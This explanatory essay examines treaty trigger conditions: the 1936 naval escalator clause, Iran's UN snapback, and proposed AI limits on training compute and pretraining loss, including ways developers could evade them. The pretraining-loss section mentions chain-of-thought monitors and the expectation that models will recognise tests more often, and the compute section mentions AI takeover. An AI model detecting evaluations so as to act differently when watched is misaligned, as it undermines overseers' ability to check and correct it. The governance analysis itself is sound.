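Treaties of 1922 and 1930 had limited the main navies, but both were due to expire at the end of 1936. Japan left the talks on a successor in January of that year after failing to win parity with Britain and the United States. Britain, France and the United States still signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which limited a battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Tonnage meant the weight of the ship with its crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Each party also had to send the others a ship's dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before starting to build it.

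The members therefore knew a lot about one another's ships but very little about Japan's. In June 1937 the British navy minister told Parliament that Britain and Japan exchanged no naval information, according to British Official Wireless' *Naval Information* (1937). None of the signatories wanted to be left with small battleships while Japan built big ones, so they wrote two escape clauses into the treaty.

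The first clause, in Article 4, would raise the limit on gun calibre from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Nobody had to find out what guns Japan was making, because the condition depended only on whether each party had agreed by that date. Japan refused at the end of March, and the limit rose.

This trigger was nearly faultless, but its date favoured countries that could wait to build, and it came too late for Britain. Heavy guns and their turrets take years to design and make, and Britain had started its first two new battleships in January 1937. Navy General Board, a naval history site, notes that both carried 14-inch guns because of the treaty, as did the three sister ships that followed. The United States started later, so it could switch its next two battleships to 16-inch guns, although their armour had been planned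 to stop 14-inch shells.

The second way out, Article 25, covered tonnage as well as guns, and newspapers called it the "escalator clause". It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. A party could then exceed them too, as far as it thought its security required, in three steps:

1. It notified the other parties of exactly what it planned and why.
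2. The parties consulted, to keep the departures from the limits as small as possible.
3. Three months after the first notification, it could go ahead, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

Article 25 depended on a fact about a foreign shipyard, and Japan kept its shipyards secret.

### Silence as evidence

In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons". According to NavWeaps, a site on naval weapons, his British, German and French colleagues guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed 35,000. On 5 February the British, French and American ambassadors asked the Japanese government for its plans. The British note, printed in Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February. Unless Japan replied with the information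 and assurances by then, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that it was exceeding the limits.

Japan replied a week later and refused to give any details. It would discuss limits on the total size of fleets, but saw no point in exchanging information without such limits. According to Press Association's *Details Refused*, Japan also saw "no logical reasoning" in the British assumption that it was building oversized ships because it would not describe them.

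Japan had a point, since a government may keep quiet for many reasons. Suppose the odds were three to one, based on the attachés' reports, that the ships were oversized. Suppose also that Japan would certainly have refused to answer if they were, but might have refused half the time even if they were smaller, out of habitual secrecy or resentment at being questioned under a treaty it had rejected. The refusal then doubles the odds to six to one and raises the probability from 75% to about 86%, though most of that confidence still comes from the reports. The refusal is stronger evidence if a Japan with smaller ships would have been keen to give an assurance, which might have kept British and American ships small. Either way, it does not indicate how big the ships were.

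The American government was uneasy about acting on suspicion without proof. Moffat recorded in an internal memorandum (*500.A15A5 Construction/128*) that the navy wanted to use Article 25, but Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, thought the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised or built ships that exceeded the treaty's limits. Davis preferred Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances that affected a party's security. But Article 26 released a party only from its building programme for the current year, while Article 25 could lift the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty's life.

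On 8 March, Secretary of State Hull (1938) conceded in *500.A15A5 Construction/127* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. Within days he accepted the use of Article 25, provided the other parties agreed, and proposed wording for the notice. Hull wrote in *500.A15A5 Construction/133* that Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. The British notice of 31 March, quoted in the Wairarapa Times-Age (1938), similarly said of the reports that Britain had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct". The United States gave notice the same day, and Japan indicated that it would not reply, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938).

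The signatories themselves created the rule that silence was equivalent to an oversized ship. They did so in the February notes, since Article 25 contained no such rule, and it held because none of them had any reason to challenge it. Japan could object but had no standing under the treaty. The result also required nothing of Japan, because Britain and the United States were only releasing themselves from the treaty's limits. A government will meet much more resistance if it treats a rival's silence as grounds for making the rival stop something.

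### The rise to 45,000 tons

The consultations began in London on 12 April. Ambassador Kennedy reported in *500.A15A5 Construction/154* that the French feared a building race among the European navies if the parties set no new limit. France intended to stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, according to Press Association's *Navy Strength*. The British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none.

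The Americans had wanted no upper limit. In May, Hull told Kennedy in *500.A15A5 Construction/167* to offer the British a choice between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for everyone. He could be blunt because, if the talks failed, any party that had given notice could build what it liked after the three-month waiting period. The government that wanted the largest ships therefore had the least to lose. The treaty counted a month as thirty days, so the waiting period ended on 29 June. Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons on 30 June.

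Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) records the navy minister telling Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the three could agree on. Britain announced that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Germany, which had a separate naval agreement with Britain, signed a similar protocol that day, and the Soviet Union followed on 6 July.

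By then Japan had laid the keels of both ships, the *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the ambassadors' inquiry, and the *Musashi* on 29 March 1938, two days before Britain and the United States gave notice.

| | Tons | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit, 1936 | 35,000 | 14-inch |
| Limit from 1 April 1937 | 35,000 | 16-inch |
| British, German and French attachés' estimate of the new Japanese ships | 45,000 | 16-inch |
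| Limit from 30 June 1938 | 45,000 | 16-inch |
| *Yamato* and *Musashi* as built | about 63,000 | 18.1-inch |

The signatories were right that Japan had passed the limit, but they greatly underestimated by how much. The Japanese navy encouraged the mistake by calling the 18.1-inch gun a "special type 40 cm" gun, which made it sound like a 16-inch one. In October 1942, American naval intelligence still listed the ships at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. Ships of that size and armament would have been legal under the limit that the United States had set aside because of them. A trigger requiring proof of the tonnage would not have worked before the war.

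The clause let Britain and the United States respond within five months of asking their question, and it left in place a limit that Germany and the Soviet Union also accepted. It did not restrain Japan, and the new limit did not let the signatories match the *Yamato*. The clause may even have given Japan an excuse, since Japanese naval circles said in April that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others went above 35,000 tons, although it was already building them. It is impossible to tell how well the 45,000-ton limit would have lasted, because war broke out in Europe fourteen months after it was agreed and the treaty allowed countries at war to suspend it.

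### Three hundred kilograms and one year

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, which is enough for power stations, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. This limit was measured as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, and was equivalent to about 203 kilograms of uranium. For ten years Iran would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.

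The negotiators chose these figures so that Iran would need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits, compared with two or three months before the deal. This period, called the breakout time, did not include the time needed to build the weapon.

A rough calculation shows how the limits combine. The permitted stock contained 203 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kilograms in the IAEA's significant quantity. Iran would have had to start from natural uranium for the rest. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and enriching 25 kilograms of uranium-235 to weapons grade would take about 4,400 of them with the help of the permitted stock. If each old centrifuge manages about 0.9 units a year:

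breakout time ≈ 4,400 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

With a little over four times the stock, Iran could have done without natural uranium. The enrichment work would have fallen to about 1,500 units, and the same centrifuges would have finished it in roughly four months. A limit on either centrifuges or the stock alone would therefore have been a poor proxy for breakout time.

The one-year breakout time was meant to give other governments time to notice and respond. The deal's dispute procedure, which went through a joint commission and then foreign ministers, could take five weeks or more, and the return of UN sanctions another 30 days. That process fit within a year, but by 2022 American officials estimated the breakout time at a few weeks, which was too short to complete it.

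### Reversing the vote

The Security Council normally acts only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) votes against. Under that rule, lifting the sanctions on Iran would have been risky for the Western governments, because Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015 to endorse the deal, reverses the vote in a procedure known as snapback:

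1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. Any member of the Council can propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council has to vote on it within 30 days of the notification.
4. If no such resolution passes, the measures in six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight at the end of the thirtieth day.

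If France gives notice and the other fourteen Security Council members want the sanctions to stay lifted, France can veto their resolution and the sanctions return. A veto that would ordinarily have protected Iran works against it, and a permanent member that participates in the deal can restore sanctions without allies. No adjudicator rules on the alleged breach, because the notifying state only has to believe that a breach occurred to start the process.

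Exceeding a numerical limit did not automatically start this procedure. In 2016 Iran twice held slightly more than the 130 tonnes of heavy water, used in some reactors, that the deal envisaged. It sent the excess abroad, and nobody took the matter to the Council. In July 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions, Iran deliberately passed the 300-kilogram limit. Britain, France and Germany still waited six years to use snapback. It would restore all the Council's sanctions at once, with no milder first step, and Iran had declared in the text of the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. By the time they acted, Iran had accumulated the stock of uranium enriched to 60% that inspectors can no longer verify.

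### Who counts as a participant

The United States was the first to try the procedure, notifying the Council on 20 August 2020 that Iran was in breach. Iran had in fact exceeded the deal's numerical limits, but President Trump had left the deal in May 2018, in a memorandum whose title began "Ceasing U.S. Participation". American lawyers argued that the United States was still a participant because Resolution 2231 lists it by name and has no provision for removing a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. The Council's president that month, the Indonesian ambassador, declined to take the matter further, so the Council never held the vote that the third step requires.

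Under the American reading, the sanctions had returned in September even without a vote, because no resolution had kept them lifted. This depended on the notification being valid; if it was not, nothing had changed. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The literal argument was stronger than the thirteen objectors acknowledged, since the text listed the participants by name. It was still unattractive, because it let a state give up its obligations under a deal and keep the power to enforce it. The drafters could have settled the question with one sentence on how a participant loses its rights.

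Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. They had offered to delay snapback for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They also had little time left, because Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the 30 days following a notification after mid-September would have run past that date.

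On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against, and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China denied that any of this was valid. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves, in particular by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, and had not properly completed its dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had opened that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches came first. The Europeans had much better standing than the United States had in 2020, and most of the Council accepted it. But the resolution gives no court or official the power to decide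 the dispute, so Russia and China still hold their position despite losing the vote.

### Sanctions without monitors

The expiry date has made the dispute harder to settle. If the European notification was valid, the lifted sanctions returned before 18 October 2025 and have no end date. If it was invalid, Resolution 2231 expired that day and the subject left the Council's agenda. Russia's delegation took the second view in September 2026 and objected even to holding the Council meeting, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

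That meeting concerned the experts who monitor the sanctions. A day after the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Council, Russia and China were opposing a push to revive the Council's sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The mandate of the committee's expert panel was due to expire on 26 September, and the United States proposed extending it. On 17 September eleven members voted for the extension, two abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it.

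The veto worked because snapback reversed only the vote on sanctions. The sanctions returned by default, along with the old resolutions' provision for a panel of experts, but extending the panel's mandate took an ordinary resolution. So a year later Russia and China, which had been unable to stop the sanctions from returning, could stop the experts from reporting on who was breaking them. The 2015 deal might have avoided this by letting the panel continue for as long as the sanctions did, and an AI agreement that borrows the reversed vote would need to protect its monitors in the same way.

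Even a permanent panel could not have made Russia or China enforce measures they regard as void, because UN sanctions take effect through national customs officers, banks and port authorities. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions within days of snapback, and the United States had kept up most of its pressure since 2018. All three could have acted without the Council. Snapback therefore mainly affects governments that would not have imposed sanctions on their own but are willing to follow a Council decision. Those governments now have to choose between conflicting accounts of whether such a decision exists.

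## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the closest counterpart in AI to the centrifuges and uranium that the Iran deal limited. It is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, so a government training one in secret would have to hide both the chips and their electricity use.

Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms produce that memory. Once installed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measurement in this field, draw about 10 megawatts continuously.

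### From chips to operations

An inspector can estimate training compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, since they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 25,000 of them run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is:

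25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Someone who knows the model but not the hardware can instead use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model processes. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and trained on 60 tokens for each of these, or 27 trillion tokens in total. That gives 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the figure for the imaginary cluster.

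His previous guess had been 3 × 10²⁶, four times as high. He revised it only after Anthropic published information about its training, which suggests how far off an informed outsider can be. An inspector with the company's logs could make a much more accurate estimate, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as one operation. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. A treaty that doesn't specify the conversion risks the kind of dispute that the missing constants caused over Soviet nuclear tests.

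### Limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷

The strictest of the detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

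- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
- Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions, has its own ban above 10²³ FLOP.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in one place, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.

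The pause in this draft begins with the treaty, so the 10²⁴ limit determines which training runs the pause forbids. In Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, exceeding the limit only triggers an audit.

MIRI's limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, so they accept many false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both already publicly released, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid training equivalent models in the same way.

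The 16-chip rule fits the main ban well, because 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in two weeks and the post-training limit in under five months, so an unmonitored owner could break both lower limits.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three others from 2025 that set numerical limits on training compute: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Two of them also limit processing speed, which the table shows as an equivalent number of H100s.

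| Draft | Ban above | Oversight above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Oversight above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10,000 H100s; licence above 100 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 100,000 H100s; licence above 1,000 |

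The bans differ by a factor of 1,000. A limit on speed is easier to check than one on total operations, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they have already computed. A speed limit also sets a minimum breakout time. At perfect utilisation, a training run would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under Miotti and colleagues' limit, and less than four months under Aguirre's.

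### Checking the count

Verifiers have to track new chips, determine what the chips in known facilities are being used for, and find any chips that a government has hidden.

New chips are the easiest to track as long as so few companies make them. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory through packaging to a registered site. MIRI's draft requires any factory that the coalition cannot track to stop production.

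Koopmanschap and Barten list the tools for known facilities that appear in eight drafts and studies. Two of these documents are verification reports from 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Harack and colleagues. Both include a registry of chip locations, resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, inspections on demand, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring devices inside and beside the chips. Baker and colleagues arrange their tools in six layers so that a government that deceives the inspectors would still have to falsify the power readings and keep its own engineers quiet.

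Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspectors choose one interval at random, begin from the copy saved at its start, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the result doesn't match the next saved copy, the declaration was false or incomplete.

Cameras, power meters and human inspectors already exist, but no current chip can reliably report its own use to a foreign government, and older chips lack the security features such reports would need. Externally attached devices might fill the gap, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether they would work in every case. MIRI's draft therefore starts with inspectors with constant physical access to the chips. If the inspectors cannot verify what a chip is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch it off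 and let them confirm that it stays off.

Accounting for compute has the same weakness as accounting for plutonium. Inspectors can count chips as easily as fuel rods, but they have to measure what the chips do:

unaccounted compute = capacity − declared use − idle time

A site with 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A 1% error in its annual accounts would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the threshold for MIRI's ban. Daily accounts would reduce the daily error to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, but an operator could still divert a little compute each day. Because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, network monitors could detect training that doesn't show up in the accounts.

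Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which searched only for large sites and located those holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container.

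At 50% utilisation, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would exceed the compute limit in MIRI's ban in 23 days. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But that analysis covered facilities that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

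### When the same result costs less

Even a perfect count of training compute would not show how dangerous a model is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped none of these models. Kaplan also considers another measure, pretraining loss.

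Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that limit in a California law as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the change would not obviously benefit the company.

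The limit erodes because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Epoch AI estimates the rate by comparing the growth in capabilities with the growth in the compute behind them and attributing the rest to better software. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today will cost 10²⁴ after:

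log(100) / log(6) ≈ 2.6 years

The true period may be longer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. A sixfold gain at the frontier could therefore be smaller at 10²⁴ FLOP, where a secret project would be more likely to operate.

The usual reply is that the parties can lower the limit on a schedule. Suppose they start at 10²⁶ FLOP and divide the limit by six each year. The table shows the smallest cluster that could reach each year's limit in 90 days at 50% utilisation.

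| Years after the start | Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 26 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 4.3 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 710 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 120 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 20 | 0.02 megawatts |

The schedule keeps the limit in line with the danger, but after about six months, a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably could exceed the limit. After four years, a cluster with little more than the 16 chips in MIRI's rule could do so. If the parties intend to lower the limit, they need to register small clusters at the start, while the owners still have little reason to hide them. They could also make each reduction take effect by default, like the Montreal Protocol's last CFC cut, so that they don't have to negotiate every one.

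MIRI would ban research that makes training more efficient, to slow the erosion of compute thresholds. But a few people with a small cluster can do this research, so it is harder to observe than a data centre.

backslashN concluded from Anthropic's figures that unmonitored compute may soon be dangerous, or may be already. Nesov's answer was that it depends on which capabilities one fears. By his guess, Anthropic's strongest public model of mid-2026 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer methods had reduced the cost of matching it to about 10²⁶, still beyond a small hidden cluster. That supports using a compute limit for a few years against the most capable models, but it does not make any fixed limit safe for decades.

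A developer can also stay below a limit by changing what counts as a training run:

- **Splitting.** Four successive runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP on the same model each stay under MIRI's ban but add up to 3.6 × 10²⁴. The clause should count every operation that went into a model, including those behind any earlier version it builds on.
- **Post-training.** A developer with a powerful model from before the treaty can keep improving it without another large run. MIRI's separate limit restricts this. Miotti and colleagues instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, which covers cheap improvements but takes judgement to apply.
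- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires some of the larger one's skill for far fewer operations. Counting the larger model's compute as well would close the gap on paper. In practice, the developer may have obtained the outputs as an ordinary customer of another company, and an inspector would have to prove where they came from.

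### Capping the compute spent on research

A limit on individual training runs leaves out the thousands of experiments through which companies find better methods. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses most of what it frees to serve customers. The procedure has four steps:

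1. The company logs each job on its chips, with the person responsible, the chip hours and, for research, the code and data.
2. It sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

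Larsen and Dean (2026) announced the scheme on the AI Futures Project's blog. They estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI itself) by about a year. They think that delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place, such as MIRI's.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if labour stays the same and research compute falls from 66% of the total to 15%, progress continues at (15/66)^0.45 ≈ 51% of its former rate. If AI does all the research, its labour also runs on the capped compute, and the rate could fall to 23%. A cap on the share of compute used for research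 loosens as a company grows, because a company that doubles its chips may double its research compute. An absolute cap would prevent this.

Even rules that never mention compute may need verified disclosures of how companies allocate it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, which the company could evade by running the model on unmonitored chips. Anthropic has made a voluntary start by including figures on its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would monitor such figures.

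The scheme depends on the definition of capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count any job that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit that a crisp definition is hard to write. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the listed activities must slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction must still work when companies relabel or rearrange their projects to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it contributes to progress.

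Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject this because it would leave no spare compute for safety research and would restrict public access to models, and that access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore allow exemptions, including for narrowly defined safety work and product development, but would drop those two if they proved too hard to judge. They prefer false alarms to misses, so they count doubtful cases as capabilities work. Activities that use very little compute hardly matter either way.

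Training a model to detect cheating by other models looks like safety research, but the same data could teach the next model to write better code. An auditor who asks what the team intended would have to infer the purpose of the work, as analysts had to do with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Checking the logs is a better test because they can show whether anyone later used the data to train a more capable model. Before the treaty takes effect, two groups of experts could also independently classify the same sample of projects, and the parties could rewrite any exemption on which the groups often disagreed.

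Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat their basic procedure, for example by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling its research. With additional checks, they expect to limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%. Parties that want to be confident that the true figure stays below 15% would have to set the trigger at a reported 9%.

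## Pretraining loss as a trigger

A limit on training compute becomes less restrictive over time because developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limiting what training achieves rather than the compute it uses. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents and code. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error at the end of this stage, so lower is better. Post-training consists largely of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and following instructions.

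### Scoring a prediction

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers show the model the first three words and record how high a probability it gave to "chocolate" as the continuation. They do the same for every token in a held-out text, meaning one that the model did not see in training. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

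loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 0.83, is the loss. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity", because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent, on average, to guessing between two equally likely tokens.

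A model needs more than grammar to predict text well. For example, it can give the last line of a proof a high probability only if it has picked up something of the argument in the lines before it. A good predictor can also store a text in very little space, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. Pachocki (2026) therefore describes pretraining as building a compressor in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argues that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the resulting intelligence. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

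A limit on training compute does not account for improvements in data or model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark result by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. Large models may gain less from better data. A loss limit accounts for both kinds of improvement to the extent that they improve the model's predictions of the test text.

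### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on 22 November 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today. This uncertainty is the best argument for a loss limit, which could stop developers before anyone knows which dangerous abilities to test for.

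*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then move on to the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss falls, and models to recognise tests more often.

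Pachocki's post supplies only one of the six parts of a trigger condition, the quantity observed, and the phrase "other measurements" leaves even that open. Pachocki did not name a first limit, an adjudicator or a start date. When critics raised problems, several OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal. Sam Altman nevertheless called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published for some time and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits.

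*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Losses are hard to compare between companies, do not correspond to particular dangers, and leave out progress made after pretraining. Loss also cannot reach zero, because part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 might therefore be a small part of the remaining improvement or most of it.

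### How soon a limit would take effect

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

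A developer at a loss of 0.76 would need almost three years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one. A government that chose 0.70 as its limit in 2025 to allow time for negotiations might have run out of time by the end of 2026.

Nine months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend. Cotra and colleagues left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, and every figure comes from a single held-out dataset of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits this dataset is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot explain a break in 2026.

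The acceleration could also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its problems, applied all the methods it had accumulated, and then used computing power that was already available. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the loss will soon fall more slowly again, and a forecast based on the recent steep decline would give too early a date for crossing any limit.

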